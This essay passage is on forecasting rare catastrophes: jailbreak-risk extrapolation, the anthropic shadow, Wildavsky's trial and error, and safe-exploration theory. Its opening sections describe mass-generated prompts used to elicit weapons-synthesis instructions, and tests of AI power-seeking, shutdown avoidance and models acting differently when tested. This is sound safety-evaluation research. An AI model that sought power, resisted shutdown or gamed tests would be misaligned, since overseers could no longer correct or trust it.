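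Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working and the best in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 should work about once in 460 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could then expect harmful answers at a scale 100 times larger than the test, even though the test produced none.

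In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They tested the prompts on models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time.

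The new method's predictions were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. The new method's advantage was greater when the researchers predicted what fraction of prompts would be likely to draw out a telltale keyword. It was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of thousands.

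A harmful answer can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test, sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would produce such instructions more than half the time.

In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predictions of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

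They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. They argue that the same line only has to be extended further, but nobody has checked it at that distance. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when they learn what works. The forecast would fail completely if a model behaved differently when it recognized a test.

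### When small failures have different causes

All these estimates assume that the largest events arise from the same process as the smaller ones. The assumption is plausible for interstate wars, if a world war is a smaller war that kept escalating. It can be false for a system that people have tested thoroughly, because testing removes only some kinds of failure.

The risk analyst Woody Epstein recounts in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* that in 1991, while he was assessing the software for the space shuttle's main engines, his colleague Herb Hecht told him to look closely at a piece of code that seldom ran. In code that runs all the time, testers find most of the faults. The faults that remain tend to lie in code for unusual conditions, such as two sensors failing at once, and Hecht observed that the failures they caused were also more severe.

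Imagine a factory that has 100 minor failures a year and one severe failure every ten years, which is one severe failure for every 1,000 minor ones. Its managers fix the causes of almost all the minor failures, and the next year there is only one. An analyst who assumes that the old ratio still holds will predict one severe failure every 1,000 years. But if the severe failures had different causes, which nobody fixed, they will still happen about once every ten years.

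Epstein believes the same thing happens in chemical plants and nuclear power stations, although Hecht's evidence came from software. Hecht also noticed that all the software that failed under three rare conditions at once had failed, perhaps less badly, under two, and that three-quarters of the software that failed under two had failed under one. Epstein concluded that when an odd failure occurs in a well-run plant, there is a good chance it is the start of a severe accident.

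## What survivors can infer from having survived

Nobody can look back and find that their own species died out, so a record of human extinction can't be a fair sample of what could have happened, as analysts assume the records of floods, wars and reactor accidents are. Suppose asteroids have killed everyone on some planets. The people on the remaining planets will all find a past without such an impact, whether these impacts are common or rare. This is an *observation selection effect*, a distortion of the evidence that arises because only survivors can observe it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it stops humanity's long survival from being evidence of safety.

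### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this effect makes people underestimate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some past period. Let P be the chance that it happened and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that people who exist today have the catastrophe in their past is

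**PQ/(1 − P + PQ)**

Suppose P is a half and Q is a tenth, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth that each face this risk once in a million years. A supervolcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in 11, have had an eruption. If the people on all 550 pooled their geological records, they would put the chance of an eruption at about 9 per cent per million years, when it is really 50 per cent.

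The true chance is 5.5 times the recorded one, and this ratio grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If only one population in 100 survived an eruption, the ratio would be about 50. If nobody ever survived, no record would contain an eruption. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for such events people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". It covers recent events more than ancient ones. Humans had time to evolve after an asteroid struck Chicxulub in Mexico about 65 million years ago, but if a body 100 kilometres across had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to discover it. When the researchers plotted known craters by size and age, they found hardly any that were both large and recent. The shadow would produce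 this pattern, but large impacts are also so rare that few would happen in any short period.

The problem is greatest when people estimate a danger mainly from Earth's own past. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes and exploding stars in other galaxies, and these counts do not depend on Earth having been lucky.

### Two bounds on natural catastrophes

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence of catastrophes that people could have survived to observe. One example was that no other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole. People would still be here to notice such a collapse unless its cause had also destroyed Earth, so its absence is informative. The hardest case was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody can count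 earlier instances, since anyone it reached would die before seeing it.

For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late. If it destroyed a typical region about once every billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last until 5 billion years after the Big Bang as until 9.1 billion years, when Earth formed. They combined this effect with a model of when habitable planets form. They found that observers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of living on a planet that formed as late as Earth if the average interval between catastrophes were under 2.5 billion years, and less than a 0.1 per cent chance if it were under 1.1 billion. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once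 every billion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that this reasoning fails for disasters that strike only existing planets. If asteroids destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to last 4.6 billion years as one that forms early, so we can't infer that rate from when Earth formed. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes, and they rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming.

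Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tried to estimate how high the risk of human extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones, could be. If the chance of extinction is μ a year, a species survives t years with probability e^(−μt). A high μ would make long survival very unlikely. The rule of three uses the same reasoning.

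| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 1-in-10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years (fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They then considered whether selection could have produced these long records. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop science, so only species with long pasts can ask how long they have survived. If science has the same probability of arising each year, this selection effect loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two, however small that probability is. Suppose science takes a million years on average to develop, but extinction usually comes within a thousand. The few species that developed science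 would have done so unusually fast, and their pasts would typically be about a thousand years long. A past of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high risk.

The bounds fail if science always takes about the same time to develop. If it always took 200,000 years, every species that could date its own fossils would find a past at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. If extinction typically came after 10,000 years, a species would have less than one chance in a hundred million of lasting 200,000 years. It seems overconfident to say that developing science quickly is even less likely than that. They also note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

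Other species provide a check that depends less on human luck. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even the highest estimate cited for mammals is only 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or an annual extinction risk of about one in 560,000 for each species.

Neither bound limits the risks from new technology. Humans lived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, so most of that record is no evidence of how dangerous those weapons are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their result to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. If it was a third, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the chance of extinction that year was one in 3,000. That is more than four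 times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound on the annual natural risk.

### Why survival is still evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people can read the historical record without any such correction. The figure of 5.5 shows how few eruptions survivors will find for a known true rate. But survivors know their record and want to work out the rate, so they also have to count their own survival as evidence, because they were more likely to survive if eruptions were rare.

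Suppose that people had a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption, and they find that one occurred in their last 11 million years. They want to compare a theory on which the chance of an eruption is one in two per million years with a theory on which it is one in 11.

- If the chance is a half, their species had a 0.14 per cent chance of surviving all 11 periods. If it is one in 11, the species had a 39 per cent chance. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
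- Among species that survive, 39 per cent will find exactly one eruption if the chance is a half, and 10 per cent if it is one in 11. The count of eruptions therefore favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.

The combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses gives exactly the same odds in favour of a coin that lands heads one time in 11 over a fair coin. The shadow argument uses the evidence from the count but leaves out the stronger evidence from survival. The deadliness of eruptions cancels out because, once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that people survived them all doesn't depend on how often eruptions happen.

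The longer model of Ćirković and colleagues actually leads to the same result. They imagine N occasions on which a disaster could happen. It happens with chance α each time and kills everyone with chance β. If survivors start with uniform priors and count k disasters in their past, they should weight each pair of values in proportion to

**α^k (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k**

The part containing α is the same as it would be for a harmless event that anybody could count. Only the part containing β reflects the danger of death. That part falls as β rises, so every disaster that people survive is evidence that such disasters are less deadly than they feared.

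A defender of the shadow might reply that people could only have observed their own survival. Thomas answers by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies Earth's history from the safety of Mars. Jill could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so she can treat their survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes. Thomas therefore thinks Jack should reach the same conclusion, because what matters is the evidence people have, not the evidence they could have had.

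Survivorship bias can still mislead in other cases. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their not having died of heart attacks before 100, because he chose them for having reached that age. If he had chosen ten young people at random and they had all reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Someone who treats humanity like the centenarians needs to explain who or what selected it for having survived.

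If Thomas is right, the bounds on natural catastrophe need no correction for selection. The figures for *Homo sapiens* hold even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, because we learned from fossils that our ancestors survived that long. For vacuum decay, we can use the fact that our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, which implies an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is stricter than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion years.

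Christopher King, in *Anthropically blind*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what forecasts someone would commit to in advance. In his example, a coin has "zero" on one side and "one" on the other, and is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. If it lands on one, you die. Before each flip, you state the chance of a one, and a friend gets more cookies the more accurate your forecast is, even if you die.

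Suppose the coin lands on zero seven times. If survival taught you nothing, you would still put the chance of a one on the next flip at 25 per cent. Bayes' rule gives one in 258. This is also the forecast for the eighth flip that you should choose before the game begins if you want your friend to get as many cookies as possible. King concedes in the discussion of his post that the argument does not strictly apply to the Cold War, because it happened before he was born and he could not have committed to anything then.

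### Rules for reasoning about one's own existence

These replies assume that people can reason about their own survival much as they reason about coins. Philosophers have proposed several rules for using one's own existence as evidence, and they disagree about which is correct.

- The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers in your universe, or from some narrower group of them.
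- The *self-indication assumption* tells you to give a universe more probability the more observers it contains.
- *Full non-indexical conditioning* tells you to take as your evidence the fact that somebody with exactly your memories exists somewhere.
- *Full indexical conditioning*, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) develop in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, tells you to add to that fact a second one, that a random draw from all observers picked this person.

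The first two rules both have strange consequences. Suppose there will be either a billion humans or a trillion in total, with equal odds, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Self-sampling makes the smaller total 1,000 times as likely as the larger, which suggests that humanity will end soon. Self-indication cancels this out, but it also implies that people should be almost certain, without looking for evidence, that the universe contains many observers.

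Jessica Taylor expected self-sampling to support an anthropic shadow, but in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* she calculated the odds and found that it did not. In her example, the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the two were equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before it, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. For someone who knows they live after it, both self-sampling and self-indication give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk.

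The anthropic shadow can return if there are many worlds. *Nuclear fine-tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if many versions of Earth exist, our avoiding nuclear catastrophe does not show that the world was stable, because a few Earths would survive by luck even if most were destroyed. To test this, we can extend Taylor's example to a universe of 100 Earths with the same level of risk, where one survives if the risk is high and 90 survive if it is low. The table gives the odds in favour of low risk for someone living after the Cold War.

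| Rule | One Earth | A hundred Earths |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after the Cold War | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Survival is worthless as evidence only in the last case. In that case, some Earth is sure to survive on either theory and everybody in the group is a survivor, so nobody in it learns anything from having survived. A defender of the shadow therefore needs both many worlds and a reason to leave the dead out of the group. Such a reason is hard to see, since people who lived before the Cold War could also wonder about the risk. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of group makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough for the question. A group of survivors is presumably too small for a question about how many people survive.

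Thomas bases his argument on a principle about chance rather than on any of these rules. The principle is that someone who knows a coin's chance of landing heads should normally expect heads with that probability. If a theory about who one might have been conflicts with this principle, he would rather give up the theory, though he acknowledges that other philosophers will dispute this choice.

### Cold War near misses

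The Cold War is a harder case because it included near misses but no nuclear war. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow may say that such incidents show the true danger, while the absence of nuclear war proves nothing because we would not be here if one had happened.

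But a nuclear war would probably not have killed everyone. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with pointing out that people who take the shadow seriously should therefore expect to find a nuclear war in their past. If 99 Earths out of 100 had a nuclear war that left them with half the population they would otherwise have had, about 98 per cent of the people alive afterwards would have a nuclear war in their past. We have no such war in ours, which is evidence that the risk was lower, even for someone who counts only people living after the Cold War.

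Near misses should still make people more worried. We can use the model with α and β to see by how much, treating each crisis as a disaster that might have become a nuclear war. Suppose two worlds have each gone 80 years without such a war, but one had a crisis in ten of those years and the other had no crises. With uniform priors, their inhabitants should make the following estimates.

| | No crises | Ten crises |
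|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis each year | 1.2% | 13.4% |
| Chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war | 50% | 8.3% |
| Chance of nuclear war each year | 0.6% | 1.1% |

People in the world with ten crises should consider nuclear war nearly twice as likely as people in the quiet world do. They have learned that crises are common, but also that most crises end peacefully. If they ignored the absence of war, they would leave the chance that a crisis leads to war at 50 per cent and put the yearly risk at almost 7 per cent. At that level of risk, a world would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of avoiding war for 80 years.

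These figures depend heavily on the priors, and few people would start by giving every crisis an even chance of ending in war. Kennedy's estimate for 1962 was almost that high, however, and the peaceful outcome is only weak evidence against it. Even if he had said one in two, the outcome would favour an estimate of zero by only 2 to 1. Surviving ten crises is much stronger evidence against giving each of them a one-in-three chance of war, since the world would then have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through them all. Either that estimate is too high, or most of the crises were less dangerous than the one in 1962.

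What went wrong in each near miss also matters. In the discussion of King's post, a reader proposed a version of the deadly coin game in which you flip several coins and die only if they all land on one. Suppose there are two coins, and over seven flips you have seen each land on one, but never both together. You now know that neither coin always lands on zero, so your chance of dying on the next flip is one in four, even though you have survived every flip so far. King agreed, but pointed out that this has nothing to do with death, because the same reasoning would apply if two ones won you a diamond. A false alarm like the one in 1983 is like seeing one of the coins land on one. It shows that warning systems can fail, and that safety then depends on whatever safeguards remain.

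King also suggests that people who kept being saved by unlikely coincidences should begin to suspect that something was protecting them, just as someone who sees a coin land heads a thousand times should check whether it has two heads. For the Cold War, a plausible explanation is that leaders and officers are very reluctant to start a nuclear war, even when their instruments indicate an attack or their advisers recommend launching. If so, the record is good evidence of safety only while such people still make the decision and have time to doubt what they are told.

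## Trial and error when an error cannot be undone

The records of shuttle flights, reactor faults and Cold War crises exist because people had already taken the risks. Before the first trial of something new, people have to decide whether to allow it. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought they should usually allow it, because societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting what goes wrong.

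### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Four days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky wrote a letter to the journal *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error* (1979). This was his name for the demand that nobody try a new technology without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm. He argued that the demand makes people less safe. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and their makers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. If a valve sticks in a small boiler, engineers can redesign it before they build a larger boiler. With fewer trials, they find fewer faults, so more remain.

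Developers also could not meet the demand to prove that no harm will occur, because they would have to rule out one hypothetical accident after another, and critics can always think of more. Wildavsky doubted that the steam engine would have met this demand.

Existing dangers also continue while people wait for proof of safety. In Michael Phillips's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky gave the example of chlorinated drinking water. Chlorine forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but it protects people from worse illnesses carried by untreated water. A regulator who insisted on a harmless additive would have left people exposed to those illnesses.

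Precautions also cost money, and Wildavsky thought that wealth itself protects people. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Such comparisons may overstate the effect of income, since good health also makes it easier to earn more.

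Wildavsky developed these arguments in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he contrasted *anticipation* with *resilience*. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience is the ability to respond to a harm after it happens, recover, and do better next time. It depends on resources with many uses, such as knowledge, wealth and good communications. One of his examples was AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy because nobody had foreseen the disease, but an active biotechnology industry already existed and could work on one.

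According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, he also supported his argument with ecological research showing that populations in stable, mild environments cope worse with occasional climate extremes. A society that prevents every small upset might similarly lose the ability to deal with a large one.

He accepted anticipation in some cases. He told Phillips that we should prevent a danger when we know what will happen, how and when, and what to do about it without making things worse. Many public-health measures meet these conditions. In his 1979 letter he also favoured guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they arose. He wanted a mixture of energy sources, so that no single failure would be crippling, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

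### Harms that leave nobody to recover

Resilience is no help against a disaster that leaves no one to recover from it. Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation make this problem worse, because they require detailed knowledge of a danger before anyone acts to prevent it. For most dangers, people can get that knowledge from early accidents. If the first accident would leave no survivors, they have to act with less knowledge or not act at all.

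Ten years before Wildavsky's book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) acknowledged this difficulty in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They accepted that when a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they added that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, while only a few might really happen, and that a society that prepared for all of them could exhaust itself.

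Defenders of resilience therefore reply that unrecoverable errors are fewer than people claim. Wildavsky told Phillips that he had looked for important developments that anyone had predicted in his lifetime and had found none. He concluded that many of the evils people spend money to prevent would never have occurred, or would have been mild. He also thought that releasing genetically engineered organisms had large benefits and remote dangers, since nobody had even caught a cold from one. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Resilience Strategy*, defenders in the AI debate add that precaution has its own dangers, such as concentrating power in established companies.

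The reply is somewhat persuasive, but Wildavsky overstated it. The chemists who warned in 1974 about the ozone layer made an important and correct prediction. A few years without illness also provide little evidence about a harm that might follow one release in a million.

Suppose people claim that each of 100 new technologies could cause an unrecoverable disaster, and they are right about only one. Banning all 100 would waste 99 good inventions, but allowing all 100 would end in disaster. Having so many false alarms is a reason to find out which claim is true. It would justify ignoring all the claims only if finding out were impossible or the possible loss were small.

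### Why a thorough learner gets destroyed

Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring the most reward. It has to explore, because an action it has never tried might be better than those it has tried. A *trap* is a state from which the agent cannot return to its earlier options.

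Most of the theory assumes that traps don't exist, usually by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other if it takes the right actions. The agent can then try everything, because it can recover from any mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without this assumption. They considered agents that are certain to eventually act as well as possible in any environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. This standard is lenient in one respect, because it requires only that the agent do as well as it can from its current situation. An agent trapped in a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as it can there.

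They proved that even so, such an agent will sooner or later be either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof has two steps:

1. The agent can never permanently stop trying anything. Suppose it gave up on some sequence of actions after the hundredth attempt. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen so far but would give it the highest reward forever after attempt 101. To be sure of doing well in that environment too, it has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt.
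2. Some of the things it keeps trying can destroy it. If each attempt carries at least a 1 per cent chance of destruction, it has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts, and its chance of survival falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because anyone who can act freely in the real world could seriously harm themselves. The theorem also assumes that the agent never finds a way to get nearly the highest possible reward forever, since it could then stop exploring.

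Only learners that refuse to rule out any possibility in advance, however far-fetched, are doomed in this way. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. He was relying on a prior belief to avoid a dangerous test, and a machine can do the same.

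They give an example of an agent that does this. Button A always gives half a point. Button B either never gives anything or starts giving a full point at some unknown moment and does so ever after. The agent begins with a 50 per cent chance that B never gives a point and a 25 per cent chance that it does from the start, so trying B once is worth the lost half point. If it presses B on turn 100 and gets nothing, it should now see only a one in 103 chance that B will ever give a point, and pressing it again is no longer worthwhile. If B starts giving points on turn 150, the agent will never know. A learner that can stop exploring may miss something good, much as diners who stay away after one bad meal never discover that the restaurant is usually excellent.

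### Asking a mentor

A learner can avoid some fatal experiments by watching someone who already knows what to do. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and hands over control less and less often.

The mentor need not be an expert, but the designers have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear. They could instead ask a supervisor to veto dangerous actions, which Cohen and colleagues think is better when the supervisor can recognize the danger in time. But a person may avoid an elaborate, disastrous course of action only because it would never occur to them, and may not see the danger if a machine begins it.

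A mentor is of limited use if the learner has to ask all the time. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, a learner that doesn't ask all the time will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They imagine situations arranged along a line divided into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a learner that knows the safe action in one section still has no information about which is safe in the next.

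Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the wrong action carries a one in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average. A learner that has asked about only a few sections has to guess in nearly all the others, and it will be wrong about half the time. Each mistake is so unlikely to cause harm that experience won't correct it. But over a million decisions, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 270,000, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

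Plaut and colleagues also found a method that works when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Their learner predicts what the mentor would do, and asks for help if the situation is too unlike every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. Mistakes are rare because the learner can predict the mentor well, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. The more decisions the learner has to make, the closer its extra risk of catastrophe gets to zero, and the smaller the share on which it asks for help.

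This learner only had to avoid disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do useful work and whose actions determine which situations they face next. The paper uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why such agents need help. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It cannot tell from experience which is which, and it can choose only once. A mentor who knows the answer solves the problem with one demonstration.

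They proved that their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rarer. The number of requests grows roughly in proportion to

**T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))**

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. With one measurement and a million decisions, and ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 requests. With ten measurements it is about 530,000, so the agent asks more than half the time. Describing a hospital ward or a busy street would take far more than ten, and the researchers say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

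The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The mentor is safe. The theorem promises only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may cause a disaster too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system at all.
- Similar situations call for similar actions. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1-millimetre one. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the agent would need a way of describing spots that treated these two as very different.
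- The agent always notices when a situation is unfamiliar. Nobody yet knows how to build a detector that does this perfectly.
- The agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, and knows in advance what kinds of rule the mentor might be following.

A surgeon can teach a surgical robot what others have learned from earlier surgeons' mistakes, without repeating the harm. Nobody has such experience to pass on about a catastrophe that has never happened.

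### When waiting is worth the cost

If no mentor exists, people can still wait in the hope of learning more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when acting would be irreversible and new information may arrive. Economists call this *option value*. Someone who compares only the average benefits and costs of acting today will leave it out.

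A hypothetical project has a 99.5 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Delaying it by a year would reduce the gain to 9.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 | 4.95 |
| Wait for a perfect test, and act only if the project is safe | 0.995 × 9 | 8.955 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 1,000 | 3.955 |

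Waiting for the test is better than acting now, which is better than never acting. Even an imperfect test can justify the delay. If it never flagged a safe project as dangerous, it would need to detect only a fifth of the dangerous projects. If it wrongly flagged one safe project in ten, it would need to detect about 38 per cent of the dangerous ones.

Waiting without a test is the worst of the three choices, because the project is just as dangerous a year later and worth less. If each further year also reduced the gain by 1, the average result would fall slightly below zero after five years, and people would abandon the project without having learned anything new about its safety. Wildavsky worried about this kind of loss. If the gain were a vaccine, for example, people would die during the delay.

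Delay is therefore useful only if something other than the dangerous trial can provide information. Someone who proposes a pause should be able to say what people will find out during it and how those findings could change the decision.

### Substitutes for the dangerous trial

Wildavsky wrote in his 1979 letter that anticipating a risk depends on experience or theory, and that "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." This is too stark, because people can often get experience of something safer that resembles the danger, though they then need a reason to think the resemblance holds.

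| Substitute | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scale model | Towing a small hull through a tank | The harm works the same way at full size |
| Simulation | Letting a driving program practise on virtual roads | The simulation includes whatever causes the harm |
| Staged exposure | Raising the dose of a drug in steps | A warning comes while it is still possible to turn back |
| Natural experiment | Comparing places with high and low natural radiation | The people are otherwise alike, and natural exposure has the same effect as artificial exposure |
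| Theory | Calculating the load a bridge can carry | The laws apply to the new case, and nobody has left out a mechanism |

The assumption about scale can fail for simple reasons. If engineers double every length of a bridge, it becomes eight times as heavy, but the cross-sections of its beams are only four times as large, so a model may stand while a full-sized copy collapses. Engineers can correct for this because they know how weight and strength change with size, but they can't correct for an effect they don't know about.

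Test pilots use staged exposure when they fly a new aircraft gently at first and only later take it towards its limits. Cohen and colleagues describe similar methods for machines, in which an agent takes only actions that it can probably come back from, or that probably lead to situations like ones it has already seen. Such an agent has to judge whether a step is reversible before taking it. It may also go wrong if harm builds up unnoticed, as when a poison accumulates in the body for years before causing symptoms.

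Small harms could also provide information. Plaut and colleagues note that someone who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food. This kind of learning is close to what Wildavsky had in mind, but their mathematical model does not yet include it. It works if the small and large harms share a cause, but learning to avoid spoiled meat does not help a cook recognize a poisonous mushroom.

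Combining substitutes helps most when they depend on different assumptions. Two simulations built from the same equations will agree even if the equations are wrong. A simulation and a natural experiment are less likely to be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is better evidence.

### Can anyone learn a skill without practice?

People disagree about how much trial and error such substitutes can replace. The essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how some part of the world works, so someone who already understands that part does not need practice. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game.

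The essay's author concedes that in most real cases nobody gives us the rules, and that practice is often the most efficient way to discover them, but does not treat practice as necessary. In the discussion, the author claims that engineers could in principle build a working rocket on the first attempt by learning the relevant physics from small experiments and from ones that do not involve rockets.

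One critic replied that the essay names no major engineering advance made without hands-on trials. Another argued that no intelligence, however great, could play a worn pinball table expertly after seeing only a photograph of it. The ball's path depends on tiny irregularities in the surface and the bumpers, and small errors grow with each bounce. If every bounce multiplied an error by ten, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would become a centimetre after four bounces.

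The same critic conceded that a player would not need thousands of games, and that rolling the ball across each part of the table, or scanning it with the right sensors, might be enough. The essay's author took this as agreement, because measuring a table is different from practising on it. Both therefore accept that the information has to come from somewhere, but disagree about how much of it people already have.

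The author thinks that existing data often contain more information than anyone has noticed. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins largely from data scientists had already collected. The critics cite drug development, where computers help to choose promising molecules but most of these molecules still fail in later tests. They add that nobody can calculate a complicated object's behaviour directly from the laws of physics in a reasonable time, so engineers have to use simpler models and need experiments to find out which simplifications are safe.

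AlphaFold shows that a machine can sometimes replace many experiments with better analysis of old ones. But it learned from a large collection of known protein shapes, so it is weaker evidence about fields where nobody has collected the relevant measurements.

The essay concludes that if people can master a new field without practice, they may be able to make a superintelligent system safe before they build one. This would matter a great deal if, as some writers claim, they will get only one try. But the essay also concludes that the system might master dangerous skills without first carrying out experiments that people would notice.

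Preventing a disaster may take less knowledge than performing a skill. For example, anyone who sees that a pinball table slopes can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom unless someone keeps hitting it back, even though nobody can predict the ball's path for long.

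## Judging a danger by argument alone

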